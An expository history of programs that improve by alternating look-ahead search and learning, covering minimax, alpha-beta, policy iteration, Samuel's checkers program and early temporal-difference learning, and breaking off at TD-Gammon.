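# Self-improvement loops that alternate search and learning, from Samuel's checkers program to modern planners

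## How search and learning can improve each other

Search means looking ahead through possible sequences of actions before choosing one. A program that searches needs a quick way to estimate the value of each situation it reaches, and it can learn to make these estimates from experience. Searching ahead from a position usually gives a more accurate value than the quick estimate alone, so the program trains its estimate to match the search result. The next search uses the improved estimate and tends to be more accurate still. Arthur Samuel built an early form of this loop into a checkers program in the 1950s. Later programmers applied it to backgammon, chess and Go, then to puzzles, planning problems and theorem proving, and by 2026 to language models.

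### States, moves and values

A state is a full description of the current situation. In chess it includes the positions of the pieces, whose turn it is and a few facts about the past, such as whether the king has moved. The dynamics model is the set of rules that determine which state each move leads to. A game tree shows the current state as a point, with a line for each legal move leading to the state it produces, and continues from each of those states in the same way. The current state is the tree's root, and the states where the tree stops are its leaves. A ply is one move by one player.

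In principle, a machine could find the best move in a game like chess by working backwards from the end of every line of play, each of which is a win, a draw or a loss, but there are far too many lines to check. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 40 moves by each side, which makes about 10^120 lines of play. A machine checking one line per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

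A program that stops its search early scores the states where it stops with a value function, which estimates how good a state is, for instance the expected result of the game from there. Shannon sketched a value function for chess. It counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, takes off half a point for each weak pawn of certain kinds, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracts the opponent's total, computed the same way. Many later programs also used a weighted sum of features of the position. Shannon called his smaller weights rough guesses, but a program can learn such weights.

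A program may also learn a policy, a function that gives a probability to each available move. In one-player puzzles, where programs use search methods such as A*, the learned part is usually a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. Here, "guide" means any learned part that steers the search.

### Backing values up the tree

Suppose a player has two moves, and the opponent has two replies to each. The value function scores the resulting positions 3 and 5 after the first move, and 2 and 9 after the second. High scores favour the player, so the opponent will choose the reply with the lower score. The first move is therefore worth 3, and the second is worth only 2, even though one reply to it scores 9. The player should take the first move, which makes the root position worth 3.

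This rule, called minimax, works up from the leaves, taking the lowest score where the opponent moves and the highest where the player moves. The 3 that reaches the root is its backed-up value, as opposed to the direct estimate that the value function would give for the root itself.

The program didn't need the 9 in this example. Once it has found that the first move is worth 3 and that one reply to the second move scores 2, the second move is worth at most 2, whatever the last reply scores. Alpha-beta pruning applies the same argument throughout the tree. It tracks two numbers: alpha, the score the player can already guarantee, and beta, the score to which the opponent can already limit the player. When alpha reaches or passes beta, the program skips the rest of that branch. The result at the root is the same as with plain minimax.

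With w moves in each position, a tree of depth d has w^d leaves. Plaat (2020) calculates in *Learning to Play* that proving the root's value requires examining only about the square root of that number. For ten moves and six plies, this means 1,999 leaves instead of a million, so a search can go roughly twice as deep with the same effort. Alpha-beta approaches this saving only if it tries good moves first; with the worst ordering, it saves nothing. Learning can therefore help a search in two ways, by scoring leaves more accurately and by ordering moves better.

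### Why looking ahead usually judges better

A value function of Shannon's kind scores a position without accounting for the moves about to follow. When White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the piece count wrongly puts White a queen ahead. Shannon concluded that such a function makes sense only in quiet positions and that exchanges should be played out, which look-ahead does. Some branches also reach the end of the game, where the rules give an exact score instead of an estimate.

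In many decision problems, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ below 1. Backing values up through h steps of exact look-ahead then reduces the value function's worst-case error to at most γ^h times its original size. With γ at 0.9 and three steps, that is a reduction of at least 27 per cent. Chess and Go normally have no discount, so the guarantee is much weaker. The error in the backed-up value is no larger than the largest error among the leaf scores, but it may still be larger than the error in the direct estimate. Dana Nau, Judea Pearl and others studied trees in which deeper minimax gives worse answers, because repeatedly taking the maximum tends to select scores that are too high by accident. Plaat reports that such "search pathology" is uncommon in practice.

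In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) measured how much search improves a trained network's play in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. They played six networks against the same networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising lines of play instead of examining them all. With 800 search iterations per move, the version with search was stronger in every case, by between 123 and 481 Elo points. Three of the networks came from early, middle and late in a single training run, and search improved them by 481, 244 and 171 points respectively, equivalent to expected scores of about 94, 80 and 73 per cent against the same network without search. This decline would be expected if training teaches the network to choose the moves that search would find.

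Researchers disagree about how much of a program's strength comes from search and how much from learning. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats one step of look-ahead as a step of Newton's method, a classical way to improve a guess at an equation's solution. The equation here is Bellman's, which requires the value of each state to equal the best available sum of the immediate reward and the next state's value. On this account, look-ahead during play matters more than earlier training. The Hex figures suggest a more even split, at least late in training, when the network had learned a good deal and search added less.

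### The loop

1. Search from a state, using the current guide.
2. Record what the search concluded: the backed-up value, the preferred moves, or both.
3. Train the guide to produce that conclusion directly from the state, without searching.
4. Repeat with the new guide.

A training target is what the guide learns to reproduce for a given state. According to *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026), a search generally returns a chosen action, an improved policy and a value. The improved policy becomes the target for the network's own policy. The value can be used as a target on its own or combined with rewards the program actually received to form one.

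Step 3 matters because a search evaluates one position and then discards its tree. A trained function applies the result to similar positions. Ideally, search depth also accumulates. If the guide exactly reproduces the results of four-ply searches, a new four-ply search that uses it to evaluate the leaves reaches as deep as an eight-ply search with the old guide.

### One step of training, worked through

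In the tree above, search gives the root a backed-up value of 3. If the value function has a single feature, with value 2 at the root, and a single weight of 0.5, its direct estimate for the root is only 1.

The mistake is usually measured as half the squared error, ½(3 − 1)² = 2. Its slope with respect to the weight is −(3 − 1) × 2 = −4. A gradient step moves the weight against the slope, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9. This raises the direct estimate from 1 to 1.8, which is 40 per cent of the way to the search's value of 3. The new weight also changes the estimate for every other position with this feature.

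If the same value function scored the leaves, the backed-up value of 3 also depends on the weight. The leaves' features must have been 6, 10, 4 and 18, since half of each gives 3, 5, 2 and 9. With the new weight those leaves score 5.4, 9, 3.6 and 16.2, and the backed-up value becomes 5.4. Changing the weight moved the estimate towards the old target but also moved the target further away. The table continues the calculation, first for leaves that are finished games with fixed scores and then for leaves that share the weight.

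| Steps taken | Estimate, fixed leaves | Target, fixed leaves | Estimate, shared weight | Target, shared weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 3 | 1.80 | 5.40 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 3 | 3.24 | 9.72 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 3 | 5.83 | 17.50 |

The estimate settles at 3 when the leaves are fixed, but it diverges when the weight is shared, because the target is then always three times the estimate. Training an estimate on targets made partly of the program's own estimates is called bootstrapping, and most of the programs in this history do it in some form. The example exaggerates the danger by using a single weight, but a real program also needs its targets to include some numbers that the weights cannot change.

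### Policy iteration, and where its guarantee fails

The loop resembles policy iteration, a well-understood method for decision problems small enough that a table can hold every state. Policy iteration first computes the value of following the current policy from each state. It then changes the policy to choose, in each state, the move that looks best one step ahead according to those values. If the values are exact, the new policy is at least as good in every state, and strictly better in at least one unless the old policy was already optimal. A finite problem has finitely many policies, so repeating these steps must eventually produce an optimal one.

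In the loop, search does the improving, several plies at a time, and training does the evaluating. Anthony and colleagues describe their own version in these terms, as approximate policy iteration with a multi-step improvement. (A program that trains only on backed-up values, as in the worked example, is closer to value iteration, which skips the full evaluation and backs every state up once per round.)

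The guarantee of improvement no longer holds when the values are approximate. Chess has something like 10^47 positions, too many to store their values in a table, so a function with far fewer parameters has to approximate them. Some of its values will be wrong, and the move that looks best by those values may be worse than the old one. Oren and colleagues make the same point about search in general, that a policy can improve by the search's own estimates without actually improving. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) notes that evaluation errors can cause oscillation and divergence even with a known dynamics model or unlimited data.

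Even with approximate evaluation, the policies eventually stay within 2δα/(1 − α)² of optimal, where δ bounds the error in every evaluation and α is the discount factor (*Approximate dynamic programming with (min,+) linear function approximation for Markov decision processes*, 2014). For α = 0.9 that is 180 times δ, and the policy may keep switching forever within the bound, a behaviour known as chattering. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says that such bounds are often conservative and that a few rounds tend to bring most of the gain in practice. The 2025 work on monotone policy iteration recovers some of the guarantee by restricting which value estimates the evaluation step may choose, so that the estimates never fall from one round to the next and never exceed the policy's true value.

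Combining search and training carelessly can make value estimates worse, even when a table stores each one exactly. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) analyses a natural-looking scheme. The program searches h steps deep to choose its moves, then forms its training target by following those moves for m steps and adding the old value of the state it reaches. It discards everything else the search computed. The worst error can then be multiplied by γ^m + γ^h in a round, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, m = 1 and h = 3, that factor is 1.63, so the error may grow, and the paper gives a four-state problem in which it does. The paper proposes building the target instead from the backed-up values of the states just below the root, which the search has already computed. Given suitable starting values, the factor drops to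 γ^h, or 0.73 in the same case.

### What the loop needs

Search needs a dynamics model to predict the result of each action. In board games, the rules provide this model. In other domains, a program may have to learn it, and then the search is affected by errors in the model as well as errors in the function that guides the search.

The loop also needs an outside signal, for the reason shown in the runaway column. In games, this signal is normally the final result, which provides little information. A 60-move game can yield 60 search policies to imitate but only one win or loss, which all 60 positions share. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) identifies this scarcity as a limit on learning in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero's value estimates can improve slowly because it has few independent results to learn from,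 and its search improves the policy only while those estimates are accurate enough.

Learning also depends on which states the program sees. Many programs train by self-play, in which they play against themselves or an earlier version of themselves. This provides an opponent of about the right strength at every stage and, as Plaat points out, means that training progresses roughly from easy to hard. It also means that the guide affects which states it is trained on. A program that never plays a certain opening learns nothing about it, and may keep avoiding it without good reason. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) compared AlphaZero's value estimates with the true values of every legal state in a game small enough to allow it. The errors were largest in states that training had visited rarely or never. Programmers therefore add some randomness to the choice of moves in training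 games.

A program can meet all these needs and still learn nothing from its search. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched a huge number of positions, but its makers spent years refining its evaluation largely by hand. When a program uses search only to choose its next move, it discards the backed-up values after moving, and the guide stays the same. In the loop, the same search also supplies the targets during training. Learning can also work with very little search. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) trains on values backed up by a single move, with no tree search during training. Each program's designers, beginning with Samuel, have had to choose how much look-ahead to use in the targets and how much in play.

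## Samuel's checkers program, 1952 to 1967

Arthur Samuel, an electrical engineer at IBM, studied machine learning in his spare time. He had a checkers program running on the IBM 701 in 1952. A version that learned followed in 1955, and he demonstrated it on television in February 1956. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes two ways of improving the program with the results of its own searches. One stored the results in memory, and the other used them to adjust the function that scored positions. By 1967 Samuel had moved on to a third method, learning from the published games of strong players.

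Samuel preferred checkers to chess because the simpler rules let him concentrate on learning. Each side starts with twelve men on a board with 32 playing squares. Men move diagonally forward and capture by jumping over an enemy piece, and a player who can capture must do so. A man that reaches the far row becomes a king, which can also move backward. A player with no legal move loses. Samuel gave the program no standard openings and no expert playing technique.

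### Looking ahead and scoring

The program looked at least 3 ply ahead, and further when captures or exchanges were pending. At 3 ply it stopped unless the last move was a capture, the next move would be one, or an exchange was possible. The conditions for continuing became stricter with depth. From 5 ply onward it continued only if a capture was available, and at 20 ply it had to stop because it ran out of memory. These rules followed Shannon's advice to score only quiet positions, and they added little computation because a player who must capture usually has few moves to choose from. The program took about 30 seconds per move.

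The program evaluated the positions where its search stopped with what Samuel called a scoring polynomial, a weighted sum of board measurements, each calculated as one side's figure minus the other's. The main measurement was piece advantage, which counted a king as worth one and a half men and included an adjustment that made trades attractive to the side that was ahead. Samuel set the weight of piece advantage, and the program could not change it. He noted that if the sign were reversed, the program would play to lose its pieces, and learning would make it better at losing them.

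The program then backed the scores up by minimax and assigned the result to the current position. Both learning methods of 1959 start from this backed-up score.

### Rote learning

In rote learning, the program saved each position reached in actual play with its backed-up score. When a later search ended on a saved position, the program used the saved score instead of applying the polynomial.

If every search goes exactly 3 ply deep, a saved score already contains 3 ply of look-ahead. When a new search ends on that saved position, and the position determines the choice of move, the root effectively receives a 6-ply score. The program saves this score too, so a later search that ends on the root position effectively reaches 9 ply. By Samuel's timings, finding a saved score took 2.3 milliseconds and computing a new one with a four-term polynomial took 2.4, so using the deeper score took no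 extra time.

The memory returned the exact score that the search had found, without the error that a fitted function introduces. But a saved score applied only when the same position recurred, with every piece on the same square.

Several early attempts failed because the program could not distinguish winning moves that made progress from those that wasted time. Two kings normally beat one, for example, so once the program had stored most positions of this kind as wins, every move led to a stored win. Samuel fixed this by shrinking a score slightly each time the program backed it up by one ply. If a win counts 1,000 and loses 1 point per ply, a win three plies away is worth 997 and one nine plies away is worth 991. The program then takes the shorter route when it is winning and the longer one when it is losing. Samuel called this a sense of direction, and it works much like a discount factor.

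Memory was scarce, so Samuel had the program rewrite every position as if Black were to move, which nearly halved the number it had to keep. The program also gave each position an age, which it halved whenever it used the position and raised by one whenever it merged new positions into the memory tape, about every 20 moves. It deleted positions that grew too old.

The polynomial stayed fixed during these tests. Samuel chose it by comparing several candidates with the moves of checkers masters in published games. For each candidate, he counted the legal moves it rated below the master's move (L) and above it (H), then computed (L − H)/(L + H). The result is 1 if the candidate always rates the master's move highest and −1 if it always rates it lowest. The worst candidate scored 0.2 and the one he adopted about 0.6. The adopted polynomial had four terms: piece advantage, denial of squares to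 the opponent, mobility, and a mixture of centre control and advancement. Expert play therefore influenced the rote learner, but only through the choice of polynomial.

After the program had played against itself and against people and followed published games, its memory held about 53,000 positions. It opened very well and recognized most won and lost endgames many moves ahead, but its middle game had hardly improved. Openings repeat from game to game and endgames involve few pieces, while the same middle-game position seldom comes up twice. Samuel rated the program a better-than-average novice and estimated that a noticeable improvement in its middle game would need at least twenty times as many positions, or more than a million.

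### Learning by generalization

To benefit from experience in positions it would never see again, the program had to change the polynomial. But Samuel noted that the only available measure of performance was the polynomial he was trying to improve. He reasoned that a crude polynomial does less harm the further ahead the program applies it, so he tried to make the score of the current position resemble the score at the end of the most likely line of play. If the match were perfect, he wrote, the program would in effect be looking ahead to the end of every game.

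Letting the program learn while it played both sides had not worked well, so Samuel split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its polynomial after every move, while Beta kept the same one throughout a game.

1. Alpha scores the current position directly with the polynomial and saves the contribution of each term.
2. Alpha chooses a move by searching, and the opponent replies.
3. Alpha searches from the new position and obtains its backed-up score.
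4. The program subtracts the saved score from this backed-up score. Samuel called the difference delta.
5. For each term, the program checks whether the saved contribution had the same sign as delta, and updates a running correlation between the two signs.
6. The program computes new coefficients from the correlations.

Suppose the saved score was 20, made up of +30 for mobility and −10 for exposed pieces, and the next search returns 32. Delta is +12, so the earlier position was apparently better than its score. The correlation for mobility rises because its contribution has the same sign as delta, while the correlation for exposed pieces falls. The target comes from at least five plies beyond the position being corrected, two that the players made and three or more that Alpha searched. Alpha kept only the root's score from each search, whereas TreeStrap, a method published in 2009, also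 trains on positions inside the tree.

The update for a correlation C was C + (s − C)/N, where s was +1 if the signs agreed and −1 if they did not. N started at 16 and doubled as play went on, up to 256. A larger N makes each new observation count for less, and the cap ensured that recent moves always kept some influence. The size of delta usually made no difference. Samuel's program treated a delta of 12 like a delta of 50, whereas a gradient step moves the weights further when the error is larger. Samuel adjusted only for dramatic changes, doubling the effect when the piece balance had changed and quadrupling it when delta indicated an almost certain win or loss.

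The program gave the term with the highest correlation a fixed maximum coefficient. It gave the others coefficients smaller by a power of 2, so a term whose correlation was a third as large got an eighth of the weight. It reversed the sign of any term whose correlation turned negative. The list Samuel printed after 42 games of later testing shows an even wider spread than this rule gives. A term with a correlation of 0.45 had a coefficient of 2^18 and one with a correlation of 0.10 had only 2^4, so a few terms must have dominated the score.

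Samuel also let the program choose its terms. Besides piece advantage, he supplied 38 terms, with 16 active at a time and 22 in reserve. After each move, the active term with the lowest correlation received a mark. When a term had eight marks, it moved to the back of the reserve list and the term at the front replaced it. The program therefore replaced a term about every eight moves, and the replaced term returned to use about 176 moves later. Twenty-seven of the terms were simple measurements. The rest combined two measurements, for instance by recording whether a side was ahead in both mobility and centre control, which a plain weighted sum cannot express. Samuel wanted the program to invent its own terms but found no satisfactory way to do it.

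Samuel measured Alpha's progress by its games against Beta. If Alpha won a game, or was ahead when play stopped, Beta took over Alpha's polynomial. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark, and after three of these the program set Alpha's leading coefficient to zero. Samuel thought of learning as a climb towards the highest peak in a landscape with many lower ones, and he intended the reset to move Alpha off a lower peak.

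### Instabilities and repairs

In the first experiments, delta was the difference between each new backed-up score and the score the program had used to choose its previous move. Because the program had changed its coefficients in between, part of delta came from the new coefficients rather than from play on the board. The polynomial began to oscillate, an effect Samuel compared to that of a long feedback delay in an electrical circuit. He fixed the problem by rescoring the old position with the corrected coefficients before saving the result. Sutton (1988), who named the general method of training each prediction on the next one "temporal-difference learning", recommends the same precaution and credits Samuel with it.

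New terms caused another instability. After a single move, a new term's correlation was always +1 or −1, which could move the term straight to the top of the list. Samuel made the program treat every new term as if it had already been through several moves with zero correlation. With N at 16, the first agreement then raised the term's correlation only to about 0.06. He also had the program ignore any delta smaller than the average coefficient.

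With these measures in place, he ran a series of 28 games, starting from an arbitrary choice of 16 terms with equal weights.

| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Changes of leading term | Quality of play, according to Samuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | at least 14 | extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | at least 8 | improving steadily, still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | 8 | "tricky but beatable" |
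| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | at least 4 | approaching better than average |

Alpha won 16 games and lost 12. The score is a poor measure of how well it played, because Beta inherited each improvement. Alpha did worst in the last seven games, when observers thought most highly of the program. Changes in which term had the largest coefficient are more informative. At least 20 different terms held that position at some point, and two of them lost it and later regained it with the opposite sign. Samuel concluded that the program learned surprisingly fast but erratically.

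Samuel traced the trouble to several causes. One was that a bad move by the opponent produced a positive delta, and Alpha then credited its own evaluation for the opponent's mistake. He made the corrections for positive deltas milder. After a positive delta, the program now changed only the terms that had counted against the position if the saved score was positive, and only those that had counted in its favour if the score was negative. Negative deltas still changed every contributing term. He also cut the rate at which new terms arrived from one every eight moves to one every 32.

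Because the program ignored small deltas, it gave credit to positions just before a spectacular capture and none to the quiet moves that had set it up. Samuel therefore had the program keep the saved position, compare it with later ones until delta was large enough to count, and then correct the saved position's score. He acknowledged that this could push the credit too far back. To make the comparison more accurate, he replaced the direct score of the saved position with the result of a very short search, which continued until the first move that was not a capture. He also had Beta adopt Alpha's polynomial only after Alpha had won a majority of games, instead of after a single win that might have been luck.

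In the first 28 games of the new series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel took the fall in losses and the number of draws as signs of a more stable process, but warned that the two series were not strictly comparable. Beta was now designed to be slower to adopt Alpha's polynomial, and for part of the tests a programming error stopped it from doing so at all, which made it easier to beat. The second series also began with terms that had done well in the first, but without their weights. The steadier coefficients are therefore better evidence than the score that the repair worked.

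The two methods had nearly opposite strengths. The generalizing program soon played a good middle game and won quickly once it was a piece ahead, but its openings were weak. After 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner, one of the board's safest places for a lone king. Combining the methods was an obvious next step, but every change to the polynomial made the saved scores out of date, since the program had computed them with the old coefficients. Samuel suggested saving only the contributions of terms that had stopped changing, or waiting to save scores until the polynomial had settled.

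### The missing anchor

Alpha's training targets came from its own polynomial, applied to positions a few plies later. Game results determined whether Beta copied Alpha and when a reset was due, but Samuel never used them as training targets.

A polynomial can satisfy targets like these without containing any information about checkers. If it gives every position the same score, the backed-up score always equals the saved score and delta is always zero. In a footnote, Samuel acknowledges this as a logical fallacy in his argument, noting that the program might settle on quantities that never vary, such as the number of squares on the board. He adds that forcing the polynomial to include piece advantage prevents this.

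In temporal-difference learning as Sutton defines it, the last prediction in a sequence must match the actual outcome, for example 1 for a victory and 0 for a defeat. Samuel's procedure never corrected the score of a final position. Sutton agrees that the procedure could produce useless polynomials, but argues that the fixed piece-advantage term only made them less likely, because the adjustable terms could take on weights that cancelled it. Exact cancellation seems unlikely with the terms Samuel listed, but partial cancellation is easier to imagine, since some of them, such as the number of squares a side can move to, tend to rise with the number of pieces.

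If nothing tied the scores to winning, the program should sometimes have got worse with experience, and Sutton notes that Samuel reported this in long runs of self-play. Setting the largest coefficient to zero got the program improving again. Samuel took this to mean that the program had escaped a local optimum. Sutton suggests that it may have escaped a polynomial whose scores were consistent with each other but had little to do with winning. A reset would help in either case, so its success does not favour either explanation.

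The program did have some protection. Its largest coefficient was always set to a fixed maximum, so the scores could not grow without limit, as they can when an estimate and its target share a free weight. Piece advantage also gave the adjustable terms something real to predict. When Alpha's search found that it was about to win a man, the backed-up score rose whatever the other weights were, and the terms that had favoured the earlier position gained credit. In effect, the program learned which features of a position come before a gain in material. This was useful because the side with more pieces usually wins at checkers, but it is a poor guide when the right plan is to sacrifice a man for a reward beyond the reach of the search.

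Sutton calls the procedure very successful overall despite this flaw. He mentions that Jens Christensen and Richard Korf obtained promising early results in 1986 with a simplified version that also left final positions unconstrained. He concludes that constraining them may be essential to a sound theory but not strictly necessary for good performance.

### Signature tables and book learning

By 1967 Samuel thought that learning by generalization had reached a plateau, limited by the list of terms that people had written for it. He was also dissatisfied with combining the terms in a weighted sum, which gives control of the centre the same value whether or not a player's back row is safe. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), he replaced the sum with signature tables, which he developed from a proposal by Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT.

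A signature table holds a separate value for every combination of a few measurements. In an early version, each measurement could be −1, 0 or +1. Back-row control, for example, was +1 if only the player controlled their own back row, −1 if only the opponent did, and 0 otherwise. Five such measurements have 3^5 = 243 combinations. Swapping the two sides only reverses the sign of a value, so Samuel could store about half of them, 122 entries per table. Since tables grow quickly with the number of measurements, he arranged them in layers. His latest version divided 24 measurements among six small tables. Their outputs, rounded to a few levels, selected entries in two further tables, whose entries selected the score from a final table. He kept a separate set of tables for each of six phases of the game.

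The program needed many examples because there were many entries. Samuel had about 250,000 positions from master games punched on cards and copied to tape. Most of the games were draws, and where one side had won, he used only the winner's moves. The program went through each game and compared each of the master's moves with the other legal moves.

If a position had nine legal moves, the program looked up the combination of measurements that each move would produce. It added 8 to a count A for the combination reached by the master's move, and 1 to a count D for each of the combinations reached by the other eight. The value of an entry was (A − D)/(A + D), so combinations that masters chose had values near 1 and those they avoided had values near −1. Adding more for the master's move kept the totals of A and D equal. It also allowed for the fact that some of the rejected moves were probably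 just as good.

Samuel trained a polynomial on the same moves and measured both with the formula he had used in 1959, except that he now counted ties against the program.

| Master moves analysed | Signature tables | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 336 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| 5,446 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 50,294 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 183,877 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

A figure of 0.48 means that the tables rated 74 per cent of the alternatives below the master's move, compared with 63 per cent for the polynomial. The polynomial stopped improving after about 50,000 moves, while the tables improved until about 175,000. In a separate test on 895 positions, the tables scored the master's move above all others 38 per cent of the time, and at most one other move scored as high or higher 64 per cent of the time. The program got these figures with almost no search, looking only one ply ahead unless captures were pending. With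 its full search, it chose the master's move much more often.

Book learning supplied the missing anchor, because the targets no longer depended on the program's own scores. It was also much faster, chiefly because it didn't need a deep search to produce each target. The program could study 300 to 600 moves a minute, compared with about one a minute in actual games.

Training on masters' moves also took the program's own search out of the learning loop, because the targets stayed the same however well the program searched. Samuel had improved the search a good deal. With alpha-beta pruning and a preliminary look at each position to put the best moves first, the program had to follow about 2.6 moves per position instead of about 6. These improvements helped it choose moves in play but contributed almost nothing to what it learned. The program also could not learn anything by imitation that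 masters did not already do, although a program that searches more deeply than the players it imitates can still play better than they do.

In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel wrote that his hopes for the tables "were never realized". Even players below master strength found weaknesses and steered the program into positions it played very badly. He gave up active work on the program, partly because of other commitments. Looking back at how it had inferred its weights from expert moves, he judged its progress "more a triumph of brute speed than an indication of any essential merit".

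### How well it played

The program's reputation rests largely on one game. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut, whom an IBM publication described as a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. Jonathan Schaeffer, who later built the much stronger checkers program Chinook, examined the claim in his book *One Jump Ahead* (1997), and the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints the passage. Nealey did not become state champion until 1966, and he did not play in the leading national events.

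Schaeffer also had Chinook analyse the game. It was level until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he took his last man off the back row and allowed the program a free king. From that position, Chinook needs to search only eleven plies to find a forced win for the program. The program then made a serious mistake on move 25, a move praised as a masterstroke in Samuel's notes, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. Schaeffer disagrees with nearly all of what Nealey said afterwards, which was that the machine had played the ending without a misstep and that no human had given him such competition in an endgame since 1954.

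Later results were worse. Nealey played six more games against the program by mail, winning one and drawing five. Sources differ on the program's matches with Walter Hellman, the world champion. Samuel reports a 1965 match in which Hellman won all four games by mail and drew one hurried game in person. Schaeffer describes games in 1966, when IBM sponsored the world championship match between Hellman and Derek Oldbury on condition that both men also play the program. The program lost four games to each. The two accounts may describe separate occasions. The program never beat a player of that class in a recorded game, and Samuel wrote in 1967 that it could not outplay the best humans.

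The games with Hellman are also weak evidence about learning from search, because Samuel states that for the 1965 match the program used a 20-term polynomial whose coefficients came from about 150,000 book moves. He reports more modest results for Alpha's own learning. It produced a better-than-average player, and after 8 to 10 hours of machine time the program could play better than Samuel, who described himself as not a very good player.

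Exaggerated accounts of the program's strength have persisted. The IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel* credits him with a program that played "championship level checkers", and the encyclopedia entry *Samuel's Checkers Player* says it beat one of America's best players. Even Sutton, who was careful about the learning procedure, wrote that the program came to rival human masters. According to Schaeffer, the belief that Samuel had solved checkers kept most researchers away from the game for 25 years. When Schaeffer asked in 1992 why a Canadian funding agency had rejected his proposal for research on checkers, an official asked whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier.

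Another error appears in IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*, which states that the program recorded whether each position eventually led to a win or a loss. Samuel's rote learner stored backed-up scores, and his generalizing program corrected its polynomial using other scores from the same polynomial. Using final results as targets would have tied the scores to actual wins and losses, a link that Sutton found missing from Samuel's method.

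## Learning from successive predictions and deep searches, 1988 to 2009

Samuel's generalizing program corrected each score by comparing it with a later score, but never with the result of the game. In 1988 Sutton published a general method that learns from both later predictions and the final outcome. Gerald Tesauro of IBM applied it to backgammon and produced a program that played nearly as well as the best humans with hardly any search. The method gave disappointing results in chess, where a program that doesn't search a few moves ahead keeps losing its pieces. Chess programmers therefore returned to Samuel's other idea of taking training targets from deep searches.

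### Temporal-difference learning

Suppose a program estimates White's chance of winning at every position of a game, which White then wins (1) or loses (0). The obvious way to learn is to move every estimate towards the final result. Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves each estimate towards the next one instead, and only the last estimate towards the result. In the simplest version, TD(0), each move changes the weights by

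Δw = α(P′ − P)∇P

Here P is the estimate for the current position, P′ is the estimate for the next position (or the result, if the game is over), α is the step size, and ∇P is the slope of P with respect to each weight. The update is an ordinary gradient step with the next estimate as its training target.

If the estimates are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 and White wins, which counts as 1, the changes from one to the next are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.6. They add up to 0.5, the gap between the first estimate and the result. The same is true from any later position onward. This closes the loophole in Samuel's method, because the last change depends on the actual result, so a program that gives every position the same score now gets a correction at the end of every game.

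TD(0) is slow to pass the result back. In this game the change of +0.6 corrects only the third estimate, and the earlier ones improve only when similar games come up again. TD(λ) also uses each change to correct earlier estimates, shrinking the correction by a factor λ for every step back. With λ = 0.7, the correction to the first estimate is 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.49 × 0.6 = 0.254, multiplied by the step size. With λ = 1, it is 0.5 times the step size, the same as in direct training on the result. The program can do this without storing the game by keeping a running total of the slopes, which it multiplies by λ after each move before adding the newest slope.

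Sutton argues that training on a later estimate can be better than training on the true result. He imagines a player who reaches a new position, goes from there to a familiar one that long experience has shown to lose 90 per cent of the time, and then wins by luck. Training on the result would mark the new position as a win, while TD learning would mark it as bad, which is probably right because the luck came later. The argument fails if the estimate for the familiar position is wrong.

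Sutton also tested the method on a random walk over five squares in a row. The walk starts in the middle and steps left or right with equal probability until it leaves the row, and the program has to predict the chance of leaving on the right. When the program trained on the same ten walks repeatedly until its estimates settled, λ = 0 gave the most accurate predictions and λ = 1 the least. Training on final results, as λ = 1 does, fits the ten walks more closely, but it also fits patterns in them that are due to chance. When the program trained on each walk only once, the best value was about 0.3, because λ = 0 didn't have time to pass the results back to earlier squares.

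Sutton proved that a linear version of TD(0) converges on average to the correct predictions, but the proof assumes that the process being predicted stays the same. Learning by self-play violates this assumption because both players change whenever the program changes its weights.

### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two players move 15 checkers each in opposite directions along a track, according to the roll of two dice. The first to take all of their checkers off the board wins. A player who lands on a single enemy checker sends it back to the start. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so every ply multiplies the size of the search tree by about 400, which made deep search infeasible.

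Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, trained a neural network instead. Its 198 inputs encoded where the checkers stood and whose turn it was, with no hints about good play. They fed 40 hidden units, each computing a weighted sum of the inputs and passing it through an S-shaped curve. Four outputs estimated the chances of a single or double win for each side. The hidden units could form their own features, which Samuel's polynomial could not do.

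The network chose the moves for both sides during training. For each roll, the program scored the position that each legal move would produce and played the move with the best score. This one-ply search ignored the opponent's replies. The program then adjusted the network's weights using TD(λ) with λ = 0.7. The weights were random at first, and games could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned basics such as hitting the opponent's checkers and not leaving its own exposed.

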